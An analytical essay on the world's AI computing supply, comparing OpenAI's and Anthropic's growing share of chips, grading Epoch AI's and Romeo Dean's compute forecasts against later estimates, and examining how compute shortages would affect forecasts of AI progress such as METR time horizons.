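Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both companies kept quadrupling their computing power each year and the world's stock kept tripling, their combined share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in ln(4) ÷ ln(4/3) = 4.8 years.

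The world's stock may now be growing more slowly. If sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. With annual growth of 2.5-fold instead of threefold, the two companies reach 80 percent in 2.9 years.

| Share at the start | Years to 80% if developers grow 4x and the world 3x | Developers 4x, world 2.5x | Developers 3x, world 2.5x |
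|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (low estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic) | 5.8 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 20% (high estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic) | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 38% (the five largest developers) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two growth rates matters more than the starting share. Both rates are uncertain, and OpenAI's spending is now growing closer to 3-fold than 4-fold per year. The bottom row also assumes all five developers grow at the same rate, although SpaceXAI has started renting chips to its competitors.

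The limit starts to constrain developers before the share gets near 100 percent, because they grow mostly by taking newly installed chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, of which the two companies use 20. If the world's total grows to 250 in a year and theirs grows to 80, they take 60 of the 150 new units, or 40 percent. At these growth rates, their share would reach 50 percent after about two years. They would then have 50 of every 100 units, and another year of 4-fold growth would take them to 200, using all 150 new units. After that, they could keep quadrupling only by taking over chips that other companies already use.

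Patel's forecast is close to the slower version of this calculation. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30 percent of the computing capacity added in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027. If the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grow 4-fold a year while the world grows 3-fold, their shares of added capacity would be 30 and 40 percent. His 2026 figure looks slightly high, though. He expected the world to add 30 gigawatts that year, and 30 percent of that is 9 gigawatts, but the companies added only about 7 between them if each ended the year just a little above 5.

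### An early version of the argument

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar argument in *AI and Compute* about single training runs instead of companies. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that the computing power used for the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold per year. Lohn and Musser asked how long this growth could continue.

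They first looked at cost. At the prices Google charged for renting its TPUs, a model on the trendline would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2024, it would have cost about $450 billion, the same share of today's American economy as the Apollo programme took at its peak. In June 2026, it would have cost more than the US gross domestic product. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass that level only 11 months later, in May 2027.

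Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million accelerators a year and that each lasted three years. A single model on the trendline in December 2025 would have needed every one of these chips for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken.

The paper correctly predicted that the trend in training compute would break. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5-fold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, less than half the rate of the old trend. The paper's assumptions imply a training run of about 1.6e30 FLOP in December 2025, roughly 3,000 times as large as Grok 4's.

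But growth slowed long before it reached either limit. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, roughly a thousandth of what the trendline implied for one model that October. Readers could infer from the argument that the old growth rate would not last, but not what the new rate would be. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rely much more on efficiency than on massive increases in computing, though even 5-fold annual growth multiplies training compute by 625 in four years.

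Their chip count was also far too high. They assumed that data centres received the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue, although data centre chips cost much more than its average chip. Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips from the five largest designers in total through 2025, fewer than Lohn and Musser assumed for a single year. The error hardly affected their conclusion, because at 11.5-fold annual growth a tenfold error moves the limit by less than a year.

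The newer version of the argument is much more sensitive to errors in the starting share. If developers' computing power grows 4-fold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, a tenfold error in that share would move the date by almost five years (ln(10) ÷ ln(1.6) = 4.9). The estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power are much more accurate than that, but even a 1.5-fold error would move the date by about ten months.

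### How developers could get around the limit

If AI companies spent more, the world could make more chips. The stock of chips would then grow faster, and developers could keep scaling up their training runs without using a larger share of it. But capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. If price-performance improves by 30 percent a year, quadrupling the computing power sold each year would require spending to roughly triple each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

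Lenders have so far been willing to advance large sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for computing equipment and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, and Google supported the data centre leases. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the part without a guarantee.

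This is good evidence that financing was not the main limit in mid-2026, but weaker evidence for 2029, when the sums would be about 200 times as large and neither Broadcom nor Google could guarantee more than a small part of them. It also takes time to turn money into computing power. Developers can rent a few chips immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build, Epoch AI estimates, and a major factory upgrade takes about two. Spending would therefore have to accelerate well before the leading developers ran out of room to expand.

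Developers can also get closer to the ceiling by outbidding other users for computing capacity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Patel says that a megawatt of computing capacity typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Anthropic can therefore pay far more for a megawatt than a company that earns only slightly more than the usual cost.

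Some owners have already found it more profitable to rent out their chips than to use them. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 280,000 H100e, along with part of a second one, for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, probably equal to another 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month. Google's price works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the typical price for long-term contracts in August 2025.

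Higher prices would slow this process. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 percent of the world's new capacity in 2028. Many chips are also committed under multi-year contracts, and Google and Meta may not want to sell their competitors computing power that their own AI labs need. If governments or their own safety concerns kept OpenAI and Anthropic from selling their best models, the two companies would earn less per megawatt and lose some of their advantage in bidding for capacity.

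A developer can also enlarge its biggest run by spreading it over several sites or training for longer. Anthropic's largest site held about 40 percent of its computing power at the end of 2025, so combining all its sites would have allowed a run about 2.5 times as large. Also doubling the length of the run would have made it five times as large. But a developer can make these gains only once. If its computing power grows fourfold per year, a fivefold increase equals about 14 months of growth.

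Training across many sites is also hard because slow connections between them leave chips idle. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and Patel gives it as one reason why developers train on only part of their chips. The drawback of long runs is that the developer keeps using an old design while its researchers find better ones and faster chips become available.

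Developers may not need to combine sites for some time, because single sites are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold per year. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to reach 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, more than twice what OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2025.

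## Two compute forecasts compared with what happened

Two published forecasts, by Epoch AI in August 2024 and Romeo Dean in April 2025, cover the whole calculation from chip production to future training runs. Readers can now compare parts of both with later estimates. Both forecasters started with what factories could make, rather than total chip sales, and looked for the scarcest input.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

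In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP and need almost 20 million H100e. Epoch AI considered whether growth would be limited by the supply of electricity, chips or training data, or by the delays that build up inside very large runs.

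The chip calculation began with TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging, which was 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023. TSMC planned to expand this capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30 to 100 percent a year. SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow by 60 percent a year, and an analyst firm expected output to grow by 45 percent. From these figures, Epoch AI assumed that production of AI processor dies would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

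Epoch AI assumed much slower growth for advanced logic wafers, between 5 and 20 percent a year. The slower growth mattered less because AI chips used so few of these wafers. Epoch AI expected about 20 percent of the leading-edge wafers made by 2030 to go to data centre GPUs.

Epoch AI then estimated what share of the world's chips one training run could use. It assumed that a single developer would have 10 to 40 percent of them and would use about 80 percent of its share for training. The 80 percent figure assumes that a developer spends as much computing power on serving each model as on training it, and that each new model needs four times as much as the last. While the developer trains the new model with four units of computing power, it serves the old one with one unit, so training takes four fifths of the total.

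Assuming training runs of two to nine months, the median estimate was 100 million H100e, enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100e, enough for runs of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Electricity was a tighter limit, allowing runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

The 100 million H100s are the chips needed for one training run, not the world's total stock. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, all of them would have to work on that run for about 260 days to perform 9e29 FLOP. If the developer had 20 percent of the world's chips and used 80 percent of its share for the run, the world would need about 625 million H100e.

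### How its assumptions have held up

Packaging has grown at nearly the fastest rate Epoch AI considered. Epoch AI later estimated that capacity would be 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, which implies average growth of about 90 percent a year since December 2023.

Chip sales also beat the projections Epoch AI cited, which were that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year.

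Wafer supply probably also grew faster than assumed. Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity for 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at 2.2 million a year in early 2024, and total supply in 2025 at 3.8 million. The second figure includes other manufacturers, so true growth was smaller than the 73 percent difference between the two. AI's share of the wafers may also exceed 20 percent well before 2030 if SemiAnalysis is right about how quickly AI's share of 3-nanometre production is growing.

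The supply of chips is on course for Epoch AI's median estimate. If companies have bought about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, the total has to grow twelvefold to reach 625 million. It would need to grow 2.3-fold a year to get there by the end of 2029, or 1.9-fold a year to get there by the end of 2030. It has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI's assumptions about a single run look much too high. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the assumed range of 10 to 40 percent. GPT-4.5's training used 10 to 26 percent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024, far below the assumed 80 percent. Multiplying OpenAI's figures gives a run that uses 1 to 3 percent of the world's chips, while Epoch AI's assumptions imply 8 to 32 percent. With 1 to 3 percent of 625 million H100e, a developer could do a run of roughly 6e28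 to 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI was estimating what a determined developer could do, so a run of 9e29 FLOP may still be possible, but that figure is a poor prediction of what developers will choose to do.

Epoch AI has since become more confident about past growth and more doubtful about future growth. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, up from the 2024 analysis's estimate of fourfold, and says current trends appear set to continue through 2030. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, again treated more computing power as the key to AI progress.

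The doubts come partly from the cost of continued growth, which Epoch AI stressed in May 2026. The 2024 chip analysis estimated how much manufacturers could produce but did not cover whether anyone could pay for it. In another essay, Epoch AI expects growth to slow because each expansion takes longer to prepare. Developers once rented small amounts of computing power, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of GPUs, and now need new data centres and more factory capacity.

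### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much computing power companies would have over the period the scenario covers. He described his estimates of chip production and each company's share as informed forecasts, largely independent of the scenario, but described his estimates of how a company would divide its chips as a best guess.

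The model's main equation is:

growth in computing power made = growth in chip area × growth in performance per area

Dean expected chip area to grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per area 1.35-fold. Together that is about 2.2-fold, which he gives as 2.25.

The estimate of 1.35-fold annual growth in performance per area follows Epoch AI's historical trend, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 with about 2.4 times the silicon area. That is 2.5 times the performance per area after three years, or 1.36-fold growth a year.

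The 1.65 comes from packaging and HBM, which Dean considered the limits on production. He expected both TSMC and SK Hynix to beat their projections of about 60 percent growth and double their output each year. He then divided this factor of 2 by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives 1.67.

| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
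| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power made (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at end of year (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| AI data centre spending ($ billion) | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| AI data centre power (gigawatts) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The stock is slightly smaller than total past production because Dean assumed that chips last about four years. He put the stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and forecast that it would grow tenfold by December 2027. He expected performance per area to grow faster than the trend in 2027 because AI would be helping to design specialised chips by then.

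Dean also expected the leading AI company's share of the world's computing power to grow about 1.5-fold a year, from around 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 15–20 percent at the end of 2027. The company's computing power would then grow 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years. He used OpenAI as his example of a leading company.

### Grading the forecast

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate | Later estimate ÷ forecast |
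|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million | 1.2 |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million running | 1.1 or 0.9 |
| Leading company's share in late 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of chips running | 1.0 or 1.2 |
| Computing power sold in 2026 | 25 million H100e | 26–32 million | 1.0–1.3 |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 46–52 million sold | 1.2–1.3 |
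| AI data centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $770 billion to almost $1 trillion | 1.3–1.7 |
| Largest training run finished by early 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (largest known) | 0.1 |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close whether "available" chips means all those sold or only those running. It would have looked too high against the incomplete total of just over 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026, but by May it looked slightly low.

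Dean's and Epoch AI's definitions differ, but the differences partly cancel out. Epoch AI doesn't deduct retired chips, and it leaves out several smaller designers. Dean counts only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's performance. That excludes the H20 and Google's TPU v5e, which contributed about 0.7 million H100e to Epoch AI's total. But his unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so the B300 would count for more because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. That would add about 1.2 million H100e for the B300s that Nvidia sold through October 2025.

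Despite the close match, Dean underestimated the growth rate. He thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate is about 7 million. He therefore expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it roughly tripled.

Packaging explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's capacity figures imply that TSMC packaged about twice as many wafers in 2025 as in 2024, while Dean expected chip area to grow by 64 percent. Computing power sold grew 2.7-fold, which would mean that computing power per wafer grew about 1.3-fold, close to the 1.35-fold growth Dean expected.

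No full count of 2026 sales exists yet. The estimate based on logic sales was 26 million H100e. An estimate based on packaging is similar. If TSMC packages 58 percent more wafers than in 2025 and each wafer provides 1.35 times as much computing power, sales rise from 13 million to 28 million H100e. Continuing the recent trend gives about 32 million. Shipments of Google's chips support the higher figure. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for a year earlier.

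All three results are above Dean's 25 million. They bring the total sold by the end of 2026 to 46 to 52 million H100e, compared with his forecast of 40 million. If installation takes three months, about 37 to 41 million will be running by then, so his forecast could again be almost exactly right for running chips.

Dean also forecast the leading company's computing power well. He expected it to have about 14 percent of the world's computing power in the year from April 2026. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e quadruple during 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, it will have about 7 million, or 13 percent of the chips sold. His forecast of 10 gigawatts for the leading company at the end of 2027 is close to OpenAI's internal forecast for that year, which Epoch AI describes as "low double-digit" gigawatts.

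The same electricity will probably support fewer chips than Dean expected, though. His 2025 totals work out to about 830 watts per H100e, including cooling and other building systems. OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts and 1.74 million H100e work out to about 1,090 watts per H100e, probably without those systems. A forecaster who used Dean's figure to estimate a data centre's computing power from its electricity supply would have overestimated the computing power by at least 30 percent.

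The forecast was furthest off on the size of training runs. Dean expected a model that he called Agent-1 to train from July 2025 to February 2026. The world would have 18 million H100e during that period, the leading company would have 9 percent of them, and it would use 40 percent of its share for training:

18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100e

At 1e15 FLOP/s each and 30 percent utilisation, these chips would perform about 4e27 FLOP in eight months. That is eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's Mythos is close to the Grok 4 figure.

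Developers don't publish every run, so a larger one may exist. It is also unclear whether all the training Dean counted should be treated as one model's run. He expected half or more of it to be later stages such as reinforcement learning, which published estimates may not fully include. OpenAI had roughly the number of chips Dean predicted, so a chip shortage can't explain a gap this large. OpenAI used most of its chips for experiments and serving users, whereas Dean had expected research experiments to take only 5 percent of the leading company's computing power in 2025.

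AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on its quantitative measures was at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. This figure combines many measures of AI progress, so it doesn't mean that the number of chips was 35 percent below the forecast. The paper also says that the group's forecasters expect growth in training compute to slow.

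AI Futures Project has also been revising the compute forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws heavily on Dean's model to project computing power up to 2031. An earlier draft from Europe 2031 described updated projections that AI Futures Project planned to publish with a new scenario, *AI 2030*.

### Did spending run ahead of computing power?

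Dean's spending forecast was too low, by an amount that depends on what counts as AI spending. His $600 billion for 2026 covers AI servers, networks and data centre infrastructure worldwide. Epoch AI's trend puts the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure that year at $770 billion, which includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out many smaller companies. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend 75 percent more in 2026, or over $700 billion.

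The higher figure, almost $1 trillion, is Epoch AI's estimate of the annual rate at which companies would be spending on AI at some point in 2026. Spending was rising, so the total for the calendar year may well be lower.

These differences make it unclear whether industry spending exceeded Dean's forecast by a larger proportion than computing power did. Dean expected companies to spend $600 billion and get 25 million H100e, or $24,000 per H100e. If they spent $770 billion and got 32 million, the cost per H100e was still about $24,000, and spending and computing power exceeded the forecast by the same proportion. If they spent $1 trillion and got only 26 million, the cost was about $38,000 per H100e.

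Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100e in 2026. OpenAI's average will be close to that, at about 3.8 million, if its computing power grows at a constant percentage rate from 1.74 million to 7 million H100e during the year. One of Dean's tables puts the leading company's spending on this computing power at $30 billion, and another puts it at $40 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion, which is 25 to 67 percent more.

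Higher prices are a likely reason, since rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 and memory became much more expensive. Customers could afford these prices partly because AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected. Dean expected a leading AI company to reach annualised revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May.

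A shortage would produce this result, because extra spending would mostly raise prices. A forecast based on production capacity could therefore predict computing power well but underestimate spending.

Spending can also rise before computing power does because companies pay for buildings and power equipment before the chips arrive. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so some of the money spent in 2026 will add computing power only in 2027 or 2028. If this delay explains the apparent gap, computing power should catch up later.

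This distinction affects how much computing power can grow after 2026. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on capital expenditure. If each H100e costs more than Dean expected, these companies will reach the limits of what they can finance with less computing power than his model implies. If they have only paid early, they can afford to expand more.

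### Production capacity compared with revenue

Dean's capacity-based forecast for 2026 was much more accurate than the WSTS forecast for total chip sales, even though he made it eight months earlier.

| Forecast for 2026 | Date | Forecast | Later estimate | Later estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold (Dean) | April 2025 | 25 million H100e | 26–32 million H100e | 1.0–1.3 |
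| Logic chip sales (WSTS) | December 2025 | $391 billion | $465 billion | 1.2 |
| All chip sales (WSTS) | December 2025 | $975 billion | $1,803 billion | 1.85 |

Much of this advantage disappears when memory sales are excluded. The WSTS forecast for logic sales was off by about as much as Dean's forecast of computing power. Dean had the harder task, because he was forecasting further ahead and computing power grew faster than logic sales. But the comparison doesn't show that revenue forecasts are bad in general.

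For 2025, revenue forecasts were slightly more accurate. IDC predicted 15 percent growth, and actual chip sales were about 9 percent above its forecast, while computing power sold was about 18 percent above Dean's.

Forecasts of AI chip revenue also underestimated the boom. In August 2025, the research firm Omdia forecast that the market for AI data centre chips would reach $286 billion and that its growth was probably peaking. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89 billion, 117 percent more than a year earlier, according to Verdict. Even if a fifth of that came from networking equipment, Nvidia alone was selling computing products at a rate of about $285 billion a year.

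Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used both methods, which allows another comparison. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50 percent a year. After subtracting likely price increases, Epoch AI estimated that the number of GPUs would grow by about 35 percent a year. A similar calculation from AMD's forecast gave 60 percent. If packaging capacity had grown at these rates from December 2023, it would have reached about 36,000 or 59,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI now estimates about 100,000 for that date. The range of 30 to 100 percent from past packaging expansions did include the actual growth rate, but it was so wide that this isn't very impressive.

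Dean's table also implied that AI data centres would need 14 more gigawatts of electricity in 2026, while London Economics' assumptions implied 9 more. Dylan Patel later estimated about 30. Both forecasts were too low, but London Economics' forecast, which was based on the chip industry's revenue, was further off.

These comparisons rest on very little data. Dean's forecast covers one complete year and one that is almost over, and nobody can check Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 yet. Both years were part of the same boom, which favours any forecaster who assumed rapid growth. A slump would test whether capacity-based forecasts account for customers who stop buying.

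The estimates used for grading could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is more than the difference between Dean's 18 million H100e and Epoch AI's 20 million. They are not fully independent of the forecast either, because Dean took his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI and commented on the Epoch AI article that gave the 20 million figure.

Dean's forecast came close because he also bet that TSMC would beat its own plans, a judgement he couldn't have made from production data alone. If he had used TSMC's announced 60 percent growth and made the same deduction for manufacturing difficulty, he would have forecast that computing power production would grow 1.8-fold a year (1.6 ÷ 1.2 × 1.35). Starting from 5 million H100e in 2024, that gives 9 million in 2025 and 16 million in 2026, instead of the roughly 13 million and 26 to 32 million that later estimates suggest.

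## From compute supply to predictions of AI progress

Forecasters usually want to know when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, which depends only partly on computing power. They also need to estimate how quickly training methods will improve, because better methods let developers train an equally good model on fewer chips.

### Effective compute

The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them:

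effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters measure algorithmic efficiency relative to a chosen year. If 2026 methods need a third as much computing as 2025 methods to reach the same performance, efficiency has tripled. A training run of 5e26 FLOP in 2026 is then equivalent to a run of 1.5e27 FLOP using 2025 methods.

Suppose a chip shortage slows the growth of a developer's training compute from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived this efficiency estimate from test results. The shortage then slows the growth of effective compute from 14-fold a year (4 × 3.5) to 8.75-fold (2.5 × 3.5).

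Multiplying effective compute by a given factor tends to bring a similar gain each time, so forecasters compare the logarithms of the growth factors. Since ln(8.75) ÷ ln(14) = 0.82, progress runs at 82 percent of its earlier pace, and a gain that would have taken three years takes about three years and eight months.

If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a chip forecast error that puts the estimate of training compute off by a factor of 1.5 moves a predicted date by less than two months (ln(1.5) ÷ ln(14) = 0.15 years). Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters far more. The 95 percent range around the estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth from algorithms runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With physical compute growing 4-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.4 years at the low end of that range and 1.4 years at the high end.

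### Two earlier projections

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. Cotra estimated the computing this would require from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. To project how much computing developers could buy, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached about 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Cotra also assumed that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years.

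A dollar bought roughly 1e17 FLOP in 2020, so these assumptions imply a training run of about 4e26 FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, the largest run that year in Epoch AI's published findings, used about 5e26 FLOP. The projection was close even though it was made five years earlier, when the largest runs cost a small fraction of $1 billion.

The assumptions for later years look too low. They imply that the largest training run grows only 1.9-fold a year after 2025, reaching about 9e27 FLOP in 2030. OpenAI could have done two-thirds of that computation in 100 days with all the chips it had at the end of 2025.

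Cotra's larger error was about algorithms. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing requirement every two to three years, which means efficiency would grow at most 1.4-fold per year. Over five years that compounds to less than 6-fold, while growth of 3.5-fold per year compounds to 525-fold. With this assumption, even someone who knew the exact supply of chips in advance would have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

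In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that covered chip production in more detail. In this model, a developer grows quickly while it takes a larger share of existing chips, until it reaches the ceiling that OpenAI and Anthropic are now approaching. Davidson expected slower growth after that because chipmakers have to build new factories.

So far, leading developers have indeed grown faster than the world's chip supply. But the model tracked total spending on chips and had no separate limits for memory or packaging, which became scarce before advanced logic wafers did.

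### How slower compute growth would delay AI

More recent forecasts often use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

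Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if compute growth slowed. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

F stands for whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. Experimental compute is the computing power a developer uses to test new ideas. The number λ measures how much extra research a developer gets from extra computing, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation describes the rate that algorithmic progress settles into after some months.

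If experimental and training compute grow together, slower compute growth both makes final training runs smaller and slows the search for better algorithms. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, which is possible in the model only if F is a power law. Halving compute growth would therefore halve the growth of time horizons.

To test the power law, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so compute explains most of the difference between them. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models,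 and two families are not much evidence.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028, and then its growth slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the old trend |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week, 50% success | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
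| Tasks of one month, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling off suggests, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Assuming that human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress makes little difference, because halving compute growth would still slow the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent.

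The model's starting assumption of steady growth now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If time horizons were strictly proportional to compute, shortening the doubling time from 7 to 4.5 months would have required annual growth in training compute to rise from 5-fold to about 12-fold. The chip data contain no such jump, so something other than the quantity of compute must have contributed.

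Other forecasts published in 2026 have mostly moved towards earlier dates. In February, AI Futures Project calculated that at 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, the scenario's final stage, between late 2027 and mid-2029, not counting delays from slower growth in compute. The group later raised its preliminary estimate of the pace to 75 percent. Also in February, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simpler model with eight parameters to predict that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

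The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, the one who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. New evidence that AI was speeding up AI research prompted the change, and the forecast for chip supply had little to do with it.

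Time horizons may also exaggerate how useful AI is in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI handled there with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Unlike much real work, METR's tasks have results that a computer can check.

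### Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Forecasters who expect a chip shortage to slow AI substantially usually argue that algorithmic progress also needs chips. Researchers have many ideas and learn which ones work by training models that use them. In 2024, OpenAI spent several times as much on such experiments and other research as on final training runs.

Others expect AI-assisted research to find improvements so quickly that developers need fewer chips. The table continues the example of compute growth falling from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year and shows how much this disagreement affects predicted time horizons. It uses the slope of 0.45 to convert effective compute into time horizons.

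| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time horizon doubles every | Time needed for three years of former progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 2.3-fold | 5.7-fold | 10.5 months | 4.5 years |
| Stays constant | 3.5-fold | 8.75-fold | 8.4 months | 3.7 years |
| Speeds up enough to compensate | 5.6-fold | 14-fold | 6.9 months | 3 years |

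Some algorithmic improvements help only when training runs are large, which strengthens the case that chips matter. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP one year and 3e25 FLOP the next. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 1e26 FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. In a run of only 1e25 FLOP, they would be 2.5 times as efficient, because the old algorithms could match the result with 2.5e25 FLOP. The rest of the gain came from the larger run.

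A forecaster who estimates algorithmic progress from years when compute grew rapidly will therefore predict too much algorithmic progress during a compute shortage. Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with old ones every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

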